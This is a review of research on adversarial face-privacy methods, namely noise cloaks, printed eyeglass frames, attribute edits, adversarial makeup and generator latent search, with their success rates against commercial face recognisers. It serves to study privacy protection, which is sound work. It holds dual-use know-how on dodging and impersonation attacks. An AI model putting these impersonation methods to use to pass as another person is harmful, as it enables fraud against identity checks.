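In a further study, 93 participants uploaded pictures of their own choosing and received them back with noise at a randomly assigned strength. Nearly all the privacy-conscious participants said they would post the result, whatever the strength. The others objected more as the noise got stronger, although most were neutral or willing. The researchers suspected that people had mostly chosen scenes rather than close portraits, but they could not check because their software deleted each photograph after processing it. All three groups only stated an intention, and nobody had to post a picture.

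The range of noise strengths that people rated seems too weak to prevent recognition. In a separate experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues altered photos of six celebrities, shifting each celebrity towards the other five, and counted how often the right person was still among a face recognition service's top three matches.

| Amplification α | Face++ | Azure | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 96% | 78% | 95% |
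| 3.4 | 78% | 34% | 75% |
| 5.0 | 54% | 16% | 55% |
| 6.6 | 40% | 12% | 40% |

At a strength of 1.8, near the middle of the range participants rated, the noise seldom pushed the right person out of the top three on Face++ or Rekognition. A different attack gave almost the same figures at that strength (95%, 75% and 90%). At 3.4, well above any strength participants saw, Face++ and Rekognition still listed the right person about three quarters of the time.

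The two halves of the study are not strictly comparable, because α multiplies noise whose original size depends on the surrogate and the attack. The pictures in the portrait and scene studies came from a surrogate that takes 112×96 crops, and the figures in the table came from one that takes 160×160 crops, so an α of 1.8 may not mean equally visible noise in both. The researchers chose the α range of 1.4 to 2.4 because it gave some transfer in their 2018 tests, where they counted a match as broken once the confidence fell below 0.5. Keeping someone out of the top three is harder, but a police officer looking through a short list of candidates needs only that the right person is on it. No participant rated a portrait with enough noise to keep the right person off such a list most of the time on Face++ or Rekognition.

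### Fawkes and the cloaked gallery

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, set out to protect people from companies that copy photographs from the web and train a recogniser on them. Their software adds noise, which they call a cloak, to every picture a user posts. It first looks through a public collection of faces for a person T whose embeddings lie far from the user's. It then pairs each of the user's photographs x with a photograph x_T of that person and looks for the noise δ that minimises

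D(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) + λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0),

where Φ computes the embedding and D is the distance between two embeddings. The second term is there to keep the picture natural. It measures the size of the change |δ| with DSSIM, a dissimilarity score derived from SSIM, and penalises any excess over a limit ρ, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.007. On the usual definition, DSSIM is half of 1 − SSIM, so the limit corresponds to an SSIM of 0.986.

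A recogniser trained on the cloaked pictures links the user's name to a region of the embedding space near T. When a street camera later photographs the user, the embedding of that uncloaked picture falls in the user's true region, where the nearest named pictures are of somebody else. The method therefore needs other people in the gallery. The recogniser misidentified the user 68% of the time with only two people in the gallery, and over 99% of the time with more than six.

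Cloaks computed on an ordinary surrogate transferred poorly to other networks, so Shan and colleagues first trained the surrogate on adversarial images, which makes it respond less to small changes. Noise that works on such a network tends to work on others. They tested both kinds of cloak on commercial services with 82 photographs of one team member, uploading 50 cloaked pictures and searching with the other 32, unaltered. Ordinary cloaks prevented recognition in 100% of cases on Azure, 34% on Rekognition and 0% on Face++. Cloaks from the adversarially trained surrogate prevented it in 100% of cases on all three.

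Shan and colleagues described the change as barely detectable by the naked eye, but *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reported conspicuous marks on the face, such as moustaches or lines on the nose. It also noted that a New York Times journalist had found the pictures in a demonstration heavily distorted. The settings may explain part of the disagreement, since Cherepanova and colleagues used the released software at its highest protection level.

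Fawkes was also less effective in a later test. Cherepanova and colleagues built a gallery from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and added a million pictures of other people when testing Rekognition. They protected the gallery pictures of 100 celebrities, then searched with unaltered photographs of them. Even with Fawkes, Rekognition's best match was correct in 77.5% of searches, compared with 93.7% for unprotected pictures. They attributed Fawkes's earlier success partly to testing on a gallery of only 50 pictures.

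### Terms for naturalness in TIP-IM and LowKey

TIP-IM comes from Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*. They observed that noise of 12 or 16 steps can spoil a face even though the numbers look small, and added a term to counter this. For a batch of N photographs the method minimises

(1/N) Σ [D(protected, target) − D(protected, original)] + γ · MMD,

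with no pixel value allowed to change by more than 12 steps. The bracket rewards a protected picture for moving towards another person and away from its owner. Instead of fixing the other person in advance, the method has ten candidates, and at every step it tries each one and keeps the one that helps most. Yang and colleagues suggest using people who have consented, or faces made by an image generator, so that searches do not lead to an uninvolved stranger.

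The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), like FID, measures how much two sets of images differ as a whole. A fixed function φ turns each image into a list of features, and the score is the squared distance between the average features of the protected batch and those of the original batch. The weight γ sets how much this score counts. Raising γ from 0 to 3 increased the PSNR from 25.3 to 27.6 dB and the SSIM from 0.65 to 0.78 when ArcFace was the surrogate, but the chance of passing as one of the targets generally fell.

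Two details weaken the case for the term. MMD changed by less than 1% over that range. The PSNR of 25.3 dB is also below 26.5 dB, the lowest value a budget of 12 steps permits, so either the budget or the calculation must have been different for those images. It is safer to use the scores to compare settings than to judge how the pictures look.

The main result, a success rate above 95%, applies to recognisers whose internals were available to the method. Yang and colleagues also tested five unseen recognisers with noise computed on ArcFace, searching a gallery of about 10,000 photographs. The best match was somebody else in 70% to 85% of cases, depending on the recogniser, but the right person was among the five best matches in 23% to 43%. They tried 20 photographs on Tencent's commercial face search, which had identified all of them correctly before protection. Afterwards, one of the ten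 target identities came first in 6 searches and appeared in the top five in 16. *Face Encryption via Frequency-Restricted Identity-Agnostic Attacks* (2023) later criticised the method for leaving the true identity in the top five and for covering the entire face with noise.

LowKey, like Fawkes, alters gallery pictures. For an original x it searches for a protected picture x′ that maximises

(1/2n) Σᵢ [‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²] / ‖fᵢ(A(x))‖ − λ · LPIPS(x, x′).

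Each fᵢ is one of n = 4 surrogates. A detects, aligns and shrinks the face, so the computation accounts for these steps in a working system. G blurs the picture. Including a blurred copy forces the noise to rely on broad, smooth changes that survive blurring, and Cherepanova and colleagues found that it also made the results look slightly better, without sharp lines.

The last term penalises visible change, measured by LPIPS, across the whole photograph, which prevents a visible rectangle from forming around the face. The amount of change has no fixed limit, so some pictures change more than others.

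| Pictures in the gallery | Rekognition: right person first | Rekognition: right person in top 50 | Azure: right person first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

These results are far better than those of the other tools, and they come from a much larger test. The protection also survived JPEG compression, after which Rekognition had the right person in its top 50 in 3.8% of searches. Large photographs were harder to protect. In a test with ten people and full-size pictures, the strongest setting still left the right person in Rekognition's top 50 in 32.5% of searches, though Azure never ranked them first. With only five gallery pictures per person, the Rekognition figure fell to 11%, so Cherepanova and colleagues advised users to change their profile pictures less often.

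LowKey's noise visibly changes the texture of the skin and adds spots, whereas Fawkes adds lines. Cherepanova and colleagues tried to make the noise less visible by raising the weight of the LPIPS term from 0.05 to 0.08. Rekognition then listed the right person in its top 50 in 17.2% of searches, up from 2.4%, and Azure's rate of correct first matches rose from 0.1% to 5.5%. They suggested there may be "no free lunch", meaning that nobody can fool a modern recogniser without visible changes. Their experiment supports this for this kind of noise, but it did not test other ways of changing a face.

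### Where visible noise gets in the way

Spots on the skin or a line down the nose spoil a portrait, and the Face-Off ratings suggest that most people would rather not post such a picture. For users, the tools work best on pictures where the face is small. But a user may have little reason to accept any damage to the portrait she chose to represent her, which is also the picture most likely to appear next to her name.

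The noise can give an impostor away, because odd blotches on a face invite a closer look from a clerk. Software can detect it too. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on pictures of 25 people with and without the noise from Fawkes or LowKey. When they tested it on pictures of 20 other people, it found 99.8% of the noisy pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were noisy. A company could use such a detector to discard protected pictures and keep any unprotected ones. The researchers also warned that the police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

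The noise also exists only in the digital file, so it has no effect on a live picture from a border gate, a phone's unlocking camera or a surveillance camera. Fawkes and LowKey get around this by altering the stored picture instead, but they can only alter pictures that the user controls. Friends, employers and newspapers post pictures too, and the user can at best ask them to stop. In the experiments of Shan and colleagues, the protection rate dropped below 39% once more than 15% of a user's pictures in the gallery were uncloaked. They proposed a second account under another name, whose pictures would carry noise that imitates the user's true embedding. This kept the rate above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's own pictures were uncloaked and the user knew which recogniser the company had.

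Adversarial noise on a printed photograph or an object has to keep working when a camera captures it in changing light and from different angles. Cherepanova and colleagues noted that such attacks do not succeed reliably.

### Downloads and upkeep

Fawkes reached a large audience within weeks. LWN's *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy* (2020) carried the announcement on 22 July, which promised that the changes were "invisible to the human eye". By 3 August people had downloaded the software nearly 100,000 times, according to UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*. The count had passed 500,000 by April 2021, when the team released version 1.0, and 840,000 by May 2022. These counts reflect interest in the idea, but they don't measure how many people went on to cloak their pictures, or for how long.

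Most other tools remained research prototypes. A survey by Wenger and colleagues counted more than a dozen proposals within a year. LowKey was one of the exceptions. Its makers put it on a website, so users did not have to install anything. However, they have to send the unprotected original to a stranger's server, while Fawkes runs on their own computers. LowKey also requires an email address and takes about 30 seconds per picture. Its makers promise to delete the photograph and the address after processing.

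Development of Fawkes seems to have stopped, and in 2026 nobody appears to be adapting it to new recognisers. A March 2025 record in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the last change to Fawkes's code as 2 August 2023, with 42 issues still open. The app is still usable, and BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* shows it running on Windows 11 and directs readers to the laboratory's website to download it.

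### A posted photograph cannot be recalled

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues objected in 2021 that a user alters a picture only once, before posting it, but a company that copies the picture can keep it and wait for a better recogniser. If the old noise does not affect the new recogniser, the company can run that recogniser on everything it has stored, and the user cannot go back and add stronger noise. To protect anyone, the noise would have to work on every future recogniser, at least until the person's face has changed too much to match.

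Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey against recognisers of different ages. Noise from the original version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one, the network on which the software had computed it. Version 1.0 did better against older recognisers but failed against MagFace, published a month before that version came out. LowKey still worked against MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers made by retraining CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, on faces. CLIP and LowKey both came out in January 2021.

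Updating the software did not help users who had already posted pictures. Fawkes version 1.0 could completely fool one recogniser when all of a user's pictures carried its noise. When half carried the older version's noise instead, the recogniser made errors on only 6% of searches, because it could identify the user from the old pictures. A single unprotected picture also greatly reduced the protection. Most adults have unprotected pictures online from before 2020, and a company could restrict its gallery to those.

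A company doesn't have to wait, either, because Fawkes and LowKey are public. Anyone can run them on a collection of faces and train a recogniser to give a picture the same embedding with and without the noise. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with half the people in FaceScrub. Before the training, the recogniser misidentified protected users in 55% to 77% of searches, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, it misidentified protected users no more often than anyone else. The company doesn't have to lose accuracy, because it can run its best recogniser first and use the retrained one only when the first finds a weak match.

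The experiments made things easier for the company by using photographs from curated collections and having only one person hide at a time. Other choices favoured the user. The pictures were already aligned and all the same size, so the noise did not have to survive an unknown cropping step, and the researchers counted only the best match, although the police might look through a list of 50. The researchers had retrained the CLIP model themselves and knew of no company that used one. The Face-Off retest gives some reason to think that protection can last for a while, since noise from 2018 still affected three commercial services in 2020. How quickly it fades depends on when the company changes its recogniser. But the main argument doesn't depend on speed, because the company keeps the pictures and can search them again whenever it chooses.

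The problem also affects tools that alter the probe, the photo used to search a gallery. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues noted that someone who alters the probe has an advantage, because the recogniser is already in place and the user can adapt to it. The user loses that advantage once a social network stores the picture, since the network can search with the same file later, when the recogniser may have changed.

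In 2020, Shan and colleagues had acknowledged that Fawkes was not future-proof and that a later workaround might expose pictures already cloaked, but they called it a necessary first step. They expected cloaks to evolve along with recognisers, though updated cloaks protect only pictures that people have not yet posted. Emily Wenger, one of Fawkes's makers, defended such tools in UChicago CS News: "Let's give people some power that they didn't have before." In their later survey, four members of the Fawkes team also expected such tools to stay.

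Whether temporary protection is worth having depends on what the user would have done without it. Someone who was going to post the photograph anyway loses little by adding noise, though the picture looks somewhat worse, and may escape a search for a few years. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worried about cautious people who post their faces online only because they trust the tool. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* raised the same concern about a false sense of security in 2023. Those users end up worse off when the noise stops working, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that only legislation could protect them.

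## Hiding the change in accessories, edited features and makeup, 2016–2023

LowKey suggests that nobody can fool a modern recogniser without visible changes. Some researchers had already accepted visible changes and tried only to make them look ordinary, like a pair of glasses, a new hair colour or eye shadow. A viewer may notice the glasses but has little reason to suspect them.

Attacks that use accessories, edited features or makeup drop the limit |δᵢ| ≤ ε, so a pixel may change by any amount. Something else has to keep the picture plausible, such as a rule that only the frames of the glasses may change colour, or an image generator trained to produce realistic blonde hair. Researchers call the results unrestricted adversarial examples, or semantic adversarial examples if people can name the change.

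### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, called an attack inconspicuous if people cannot perceive it or take it for something natural. They considered both impostors and shoppers who want to avoid a merchant's face recognition and could plausibly blame a missed match on chance.

They began by adding noise to the whole face, with white-box access to the recogniser. The attack worked every time on digital images and changed the pixels of the face by 1.7 steps on average. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, so noise this faint would not survive on a physical object.

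The researchers therefore confined the change to the frames of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the picture, and let the colours there vary freely. The software searched for one colouring that worked on a set of photographs of the wearer, shifting and tilting the frames slightly at each step. It also favoured colours that a printer can reproduce and patterns without abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. Smooth patterns look more natural, and cameras capture them more reliably.

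Three of the researchers wore printed frames in front of a camera, indoors and at a fixed distance. One recogniser distinguished 10 people and the other 143. In five of the six dodging tests, the recogniser failed to identify the wearer in at least 97% of the photographs. In the sixth, the frames never worked until the researchers enlarged them to 10% of the picture, which raised the rate to 80%. That wearer was the only person in the recogniser's training set who wore glasses, so the researchers suspected that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

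Impersonation was less reliable. Four of the six attempts succeeded in at least 88% of the photographs, and the other two in only about 16%. Those figures count the most likely person as the recogniser's answer, however low its confidence. When the confidence also had to exceed a threshold, two attempts stayed at 100%, two fell to 75% and 48%, and the weakest two fell to zero. The attacks all required white-box access, and the tests involved only three wearers.

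According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), Sharif and colleagues later argued that their own eyeglass frames were still conspicuous. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), the same group reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator draws eyeglass designs, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. *Face De-Identification* (2026), another survey, explains that this approach is appealing because inconspicuousness is hard to put into a formula, but a network can learn it from examples.

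As of 2026, physical patterns still work only partly. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, 20 volunteers wore painted stripes or chevrons, and the best pattern lowered the average accuracy of ten face recognisers from 99.5% to 80.2%. Several of the stronger recognisers stayed above 90%.

### Large changes that viewers accept

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether viewers tolerate a large but plausible change better than noise, using two kinds of edit to photographs of objects and animals.

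The first edit changes colours using a network that colours greyscale photographs, guided by small hints of the right colour at chosen points. The software adjusts the hints until an image classifier assigns the wrong category. To keep the result believable, it supplies true colours where the network's predictions are fairly certain, as with a grey road, and leaves more freedom where many colours are possible, as with an umbrella. The second edit transfers fine texture from another photograph, chosen from the category the classifier is meant to assign and as similar as possible to the original.

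Bhattad and colleagues showed nearly 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of pictures, one altered and one original, for three seconds and asked them to choose the realistic one. People who could not tell the two apart would choose the altered picture half the time, a score of 0.5. The researchers also tested noise from an iterative attack, first at its usual strength and then with its budget raised to match the size of their own edits.

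| Change | Largest change to a value (steps out of 255) | Overall change (scaled 2-norm) | Share choosing the altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, usual strength | 13 | 0.030 | 0.497 |
| Noise, raised budget | 88 | 0.119 | 0.332 |
| Colour, mild | 108 | 0.059 | 0.476 |
| Colour, strong | 125 | 0.098 | 0.437 |
| Texture, mild | 50 | 0.041 | 0.433 |
| Texture, strong | 80 | 0.080 | 0.406 |

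The score fell by 0.165 for noise, 0.039 for the colour edit and 0.027 for the texture edit. Bhattad and colleagues treated the two smaller drops as insignificant. This comparison favours the edits, because the noise grew about fourfold in overall size and neither edit more than doubled. It is fairer to compare changes of similar size. The strong colour edit scored 0.437 with an overall change of 0.098, and the strong noise scored 0.332 with an overall change of 0.119. The noise was about a fifth larger, which probably doesn't explain the whole difference in score.

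At its usual strength, the noise was the least noticeable change. The edits are therefore less noticeable than noise only when the change has to be large, as it does for transfer to other classifiers. They also transferred better. Noise computed on one classifier misled two others in 17% and 13% of cases, while the colour edit misled them in 29% and 31%, and the texture edit in 25% and 35%. After JPEG compression, noise misled the original classifier in 13% of cases, and the colour edit did so in 38% to 52%, depending on the strength of the edit.

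An editor can change the colours of a face less freely than those of an umbrella, because people know what colours skin can have. Hair, lips and eyelids vary more, and people change them on purpose.

### Blending a face with an edited copy

In *SemanticAdv* (2019), Qiu, Xiao and colleagues used StarGAN, a network that redraws a portrait with a chosen attribute added or removed. They picked 17 attributes, mostly expressions and hair colours, that they considered changeable without altering a person's identity. For example, the method takes four steps to make a photo of a black-haired woman match a chosen stranger.

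1. StarGAN draws a second version of her portrait, with blonde hair.
2. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns each version into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes what is where in the picture.
3. The software mixes the two maps. At every position in the grid, a weight β between 0 and 1 sets the share that comes from the original, and the edited version supplies the rest.
4. The second half of the network, the decoder, draws a portrait from the mixture. The software adjusts the weights until the embedding of this portrait is close enough to the stranger's, with a penalty if neighbouring weights differ too much.

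Written as a formula, the mixture is

f* = β ⊙ E(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ E(x, c′),

where E is the encoder, x the photograph, c her present attributes and c′ the new ones. The symbol ⊙ means that each number in the grid has its own weight.

Those separate weights were essential. Qiu and colleagues also tried a simpler version with a single number for the attribute, which amounts to choosing how blonde the hair should be. Against one white-box recogniser, it succeeded for 0.08% of faces, or about one of the 1,280 tested, while mixing feature maps succeeded for 100%. Changing the hair colour alone therefore almost never fools the recogniser. The recogniser responds to a fine pattern in the mixture, and the new hair colour gives that pattern a plausible place to appear. The method still relies on an adversarial signal, much as noise does, but the two portraits limit what the signal can look like.

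The blend also did better than noise on two commercial services. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, Face++ accepted 67.7% of the blended portraits as the target, compared with 56.1% for the best noise attack at a budget of 8 steps. AliYun accepted 36.5% and 30.0%, respectively. Editing the portrait first and then adding white-box noise reached only 47.5% on Face++ and 20.0% on AliYun, so an edit doesn't help much unless the search takes place within it.

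The blended portraits looked better than those with noise, but people could often tell that something was off. In a study with 77 participants, viewers chose the blended portrait as the reasonable-looking one in 39% of trials, and portraits with white-box noise in 30%. Chance would be 50%. Qiu and colleagues used their strictest setting, which forces a very close match to the target and so requires larger changes.

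An attribute edit also changes what the photograph shows. In *Protecting Facial Privacy*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) criticized SemanticAdv because it can open a closed mouth, which people posting their own portraits would not want.

### Editing several attributes at once

Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, objected that SemanticAdv edits one attribute at a time and that combining several makes the face look bad. They replaced StarGAN with StyleGAN, which generates detailed portraits from a latent vector, a list of numbers that describes the face. Adding a particular direction to the vector changes one feature, for example by making the person smile. They used five directions: smiling, eyeglasses, moustache, pale skin and blurriness.

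Their software finds the latent vector of the photograph. For each attribute, a small network then uses features from a middle layer of a surrogate recogniser to compare the person with the target, and calculates a slight deviation from that attribute's usual direction. StyleGAN generates the face from the sum of the latent vector and the adjusted directions. During training, an adversarial loss pulls the face's embedding towards the target's, and a stealth loss keeps each deviation small and close to the usual direction for an attribute such as a smile or a moustache.

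At each training step the software updates only the attribute that brings the face closest to the target, because a moustache may help on one face and pale skin on another. It also recalculates how much each aim should count by finding the weights, above a set minimum, that make the weighted sum of the two losses' gradients as short as possible. If the sum shrinks to zero, the gradients point in opposite directions, and no small step can improve one aim without harming the other.

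Jia and colleagues tested impersonation on 1,000 pairs of FFHQ faces at a false-accept rate of 1%, without using the recogniser under attack to compute the alterations. Their method succeeded on 46.3% of pairs against IR152, 49.9% against MobileFace and 31.9% against FaceNet, compared with 21.0%, 11.9% and 3.4% for MI-FGSM noise. The altered faces also had a lower mean squared error from the originals than the noisy ones, 69.6 (a PSNR of 29.7 dB) compared with 95.5.

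The elaborate training added little to the success rates. Removing the choice of attribute at each step lowered them by only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points, and removing the automatic weights lowered them by less than one point. Most of the gain must come from moving several attributes inside a good generator. Later methods extended this approach by searching the latent space more widely.

Jia and colleagues judged the pictures by FID, mean squared error and examples, without asking viewers. They also assumed that StyleGAN's edits preserve a person's identity, but someone choosing a profile picture might feel that a moustache changes it. Blurriness is also an odd thing to add to a portrait that is meant to look good.

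### From eye shadow to a whole face of makeup

Makeup avoids some of these objections. Many people wear it, it comes in many colours, and people wear it around the eyes, where recognisers get much of their information. A person can also wear it in front of a camera. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes work in which software designed a dodging pattern using a surrogate model and a makeup artist applied it by hand.

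*Adv-Makeup* (Yin et al., 2021) limits the change to eye shadow. A generator paints it around the eyes, a discriminator compares the result with real eye shadow, and a blending step is meant to hide the border between the painted region and the rest of the face. To improve transfer, the method uses meta-learning. In outline, it computes an improvement on some surrogates and checks that the improvement also helps on a held-out one, so the eye shadow cannot rely on the quirks of one network.

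Hu and colleagues found that the eye shadow left sharp edges around the eyes, and none of the four recognisers in their tests accepted more than 30% of the altered photographs as the target. They concluded that the eye region was too small for the task and extended the makeup to the whole face.

The AMT-GAN method builds on makeup transfer. A generator G takes a photograph x and a reference photograph y of somebody wearing makeup, and draws the first person with the second person's makeup. Discriminators check that the result looks like a real face wearing makeup. However, the training set has no pairs of photographs showing the same person with and without the reference makeup, so the generator has no correct output to learn from. It could satisfy the discriminators by drawing a different person with realistic makeup.

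Makeup-transfer networks prevent this with a cycle-consistency loss. The generator first puts the makeup on, producing G(x, y). It then takes that picture as its input, with the original bare-faced photograph as the reference, and tries to remove the makeup again. The loss is the sum of the differences between the result and the original:

L = ‖G(G(x, y), x) − x‖₁.

If the first step changed her into someone else or lost the shape of her nose, the second step could not restore her face, and the loss would be high.

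The adversarial aim disrupts the second step. AMT-GAN also trains G to move the embedding of G(x, y) towards that of a chosen target, so its output carries a signal that misleads neural networks. G is itself a neural network, and in the second step it takes its own output as input. The signal can mislead it as it misleads a recogniser, so the face it returns may differ from the original even if the makeup was fine. The loss then penalises G for a failure that the adversarial aim caused. Hu and colleagues found that generators trained this way produced false shadows, distorted features and misplaced makeup.

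They responded with a regularisation module H, a second network that sits between the two steps. H redraws G(x, y) so that it looks the same, makeup included, but no longer carries the adversarial signal. Its training rewards it when surrogate recognisers match its output to the original person again. The removal step then starts from this cleaned picture, and H also cleans the result:

L = ‖H(G(H(G(x, y)), x)) − x‖₁.

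The generator, G, can now add an adversarial signal to the makeup without disrupting the check that the face is still the same. H is used only in training. A user would post G's output, since cleaning it would remove the protection.

H modestly improved the measured image quality, lowering FID from 37.5 to 34.4 and raising PSNR from 19.3 to 19.5 dB. The difference looks larger in the example pictures, but Hu and colleagues chose those themselves.

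### A good picture with a bad score

Hu and colleagues tested impersonation on 1,000 portraits at a false-accept rate of 1%, with the usual rotation of four recognisers. They compared the image quality of the same methods using PSNR and FID.

| Method | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 7.3% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 12.7% | – | – |
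| Adv-Makeup | 22.0% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 22.0% | 34.5 dB | 4.2 |
| TIP-IM (noise) | 54.4% | 37.2% | 40.7% | 48.7% | 33.2 dB | 38.7 |
| AMT-GAN | 77.0% | 35.1% | 16.6% | 50.7% | 19.5 dB | 34.4 |

AMT-GAN's makeup performed about as well as TIP-IM's strong noise on open recognisers and clearly better on one of two commercial services, Aliyun and Face++. Both methods averaged about 45% over four open recognisers, though AMT-GAN was much stronger than TIP-IM on one and much weaker on another. On a second collection, of 332 photographs, AMT-GAN averaged 61% and TIP-IM 55%. Aliyun gave an average confidence of 53.5 that an AMT-GAN picture showed the target, against 32.4 for the next best method. On Face++ the lead was small (64.6 against 62.0).

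Noise that moved every pixel value by 27 steps would give a PSNR of 19.5 dB. But much of that difference is the makeup itself, which the user asked for. PSGAN, a makeup-transfer network with no adversarial aim, had an even lower PSNR of 18.1 dB. Its FID was 27.7, so the adversarial signal seems to raise AMT-GAN's FID by about 7 points compared with harmless makeup. Adv-Makeup has by far the best scores because it leaves most of the face untouched, even though its edges are the easiest flaw to spot. Hu and colleagues concluded that the usual formulas do not suit makeup and that the field needs new ones.

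### Reference photographs, and people who don't want makeup

Makeup transfer needs a reference photograph, which can spoil the result. Hu and colleagues tried ten references with different styles and found that the choice had little effect on impersonation success. The choice affects appearance more. They acknowledged that AMT-GAN sometimes places makeup slightly out of line with the face, and that a few pictures have uneven eye shadow. A network can also mistake a shadow across one cheek or hair over one eye in the reference photograph for makeup.

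Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection*, tried to fix this with 3DAM-GAN. They argued that makeup quality matters more than earlier work had assumed, because the makeup conceals the adversarial signal, and that AMT-GAN had reused an existing makeup generator without improving it. 3DAM-GAN estimates the three-dimensional shape of both faces and unrolls the skin of each into a flat sheet. An eyelid then lies at the same place on every sheet, whichever way the person was facing, so the makeup lines up better.

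The software can also use the flat sheet to repair the reference. It identifies which parts of the face were visible to the camera, and it can fill in a hidden or shadowed part from the mirror image of the other side. It transfers the makeup from one sheet to the other and wraps the result back around the user's own face. Mirroring works if both halves of a face have the same makeup, which is usually the case, but it would fail for deliberately lopsided designs.

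A better reference doesn't help someone who doesn't want to wear makeup. AMT-GAN also works better on women than on men, producing images that impersonate the target more successfully and look better. Hu and colleagues attributed this to the uneven numbers of men and women in the training data and expected a more balanced collection to fix it. They gave no separate figures for men and women, so the size of the gap is unknown.

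More photographs of men in makeup might improve the pictures without making men more willing to post them. *Face Database Protection via Beautification with Chaotic Systems* (2023) argues that many users, and men in particular, may refuse makeup because of cultural norms of masculinity. That is plausible, but the paper asserts it and does not measure it. Its alternative is the kind of retouching that video and live-streaming apps already offer. (The chaotic system in the title only shuffles the order of the stored pictures.)

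The method trains a generator to imitate an automatic beauty filter from Face++, which whitens and smooths the skin, slims the face and enlarges the eyes, each at half strength. Unlike an ordinary filter, which is meant to keep the face recognisable, the generator also learns to lower the similarity between the retouched face and the original. When the researchers let the similarity fall to 0.1, the nose became distorted and coloured spots appeared around the eyes. They therefore stopped rewarding any reduction below 0.5, which was safely under the matching threshold of 0.75 and left the face looking normal. At a limit of 0.7 the pictures looked better still, but the recogniser could match them.

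The limit resembles a pixel budget, but it restricts the change in the embedding instead of the pixels. It also depends on the recognisers used in training, FaceNet and CosFace, and a stricter system could still match two faces with a similarity of 0.5. Beauty filters also reflect particular tastes. The researchers trained and tested only on East Asian faces because standards of beauty differ between populations, and a user who would refuse eye shadow may not want whiter skin either.

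## Searching inside image generators, 2023–2026

Jia and colleagues altered faces along only five named directions in StyleGAN's latent space. From 2023, several groups dropped this restriction and adjusted the individual numbers in the latent code to find a face that misleads a recogniser. Some also replaced StyleGAN with diffusion models, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion.

Most of these methods share one scheme. An encoder converts the photograph x into a latent code w₀, from which a generator G can draw nearly the same picture. The software then changes the code in small steps. After each step G redraws the face and surrogate recognisers compute its embedding. The gradient runs back through the recognisers and the generator, and shows how each number in the code should change next. A likeness term penalises redrawn faces that stray too far from the photograph. For impersonation,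 the software looks for the code w that minimises

(1/K) Σₖ [1 − cos(fₖ(G(w)), fₖ(x_target))] + λ · P(G(w), x),

where f₁ to f_K are the surrogates, P measures the loss of likeness and λ sets how much that loss counts. For dodging, the bracket becomes the similarity to the person's own photograph.

In an additive-noise attack, the picture is x + δ, and the software can set each pixel separately as long as it stays within ε of its original value. When the software searches inside a generator, the picture is G(w), and it changes w instead of setting pixels directly. Because G was trained on real portraits, it tends to produce realistic skin and has little ability to speckle a cheek at random. It can still shift the corner of a mouth by a few pixels, which may change values along the edge of the lip by 100 steps, far more than any ε used for noise, and leave a plausible photograph.

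The drawback is that the result no longer contains the original photograph. Even before any adversarial change, G(w₀) is only a redrawing, whereas x + δ with δ = 0 is the original itself. Stable Diffusion, for example, compresses a 512×512 colour picture from 786,432 values to a code of 16,384, and its decoder has to fill in the rest. Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, found that a face redrawn by a diffusion model came out smoother than the photograph, most noticeably in the skin and the strands of hair, even before their software had changed anything to mislead a recogniser.

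### Searching StyleGAN's code

StyleGAN generates a face through a stack of layers, each of which takes its own part of the code. The early layers control pose, hairstyle and face shape, and the late layers control colours and makeup. CLIP2Protect (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) changes only the part of the code for the late layers. The user types a description such as "big eyebrows with pink eyeshadows", and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, steers the makeup towards it while the surrogates steer the embedding towards the target. Another loss term is meant to preserve the person's identity.

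Later researchers criticised the results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection*, reported that the makeup looked painted on at high resolution and that the background was degraded. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffAM*, argued that words are too imprecise to specify the position, shade and strength of makeup. Both groups were presenting rival methods and relied largely on example pictures they had chosen themselves.

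Le and Carlsson's *StyleAdv* (2024) starts from the observation that many people already retouch their portraits before posting them. The tool edits a face in StyleGAN's latent spaces, either without guidance, towards an attribute the user picks, or towards a target identity. The edit also helps the attack by moving the latent code away from its starting point, after which the optimiser pushes the identity further. An optional stage adds faint noise to the picture, as in the older approach.

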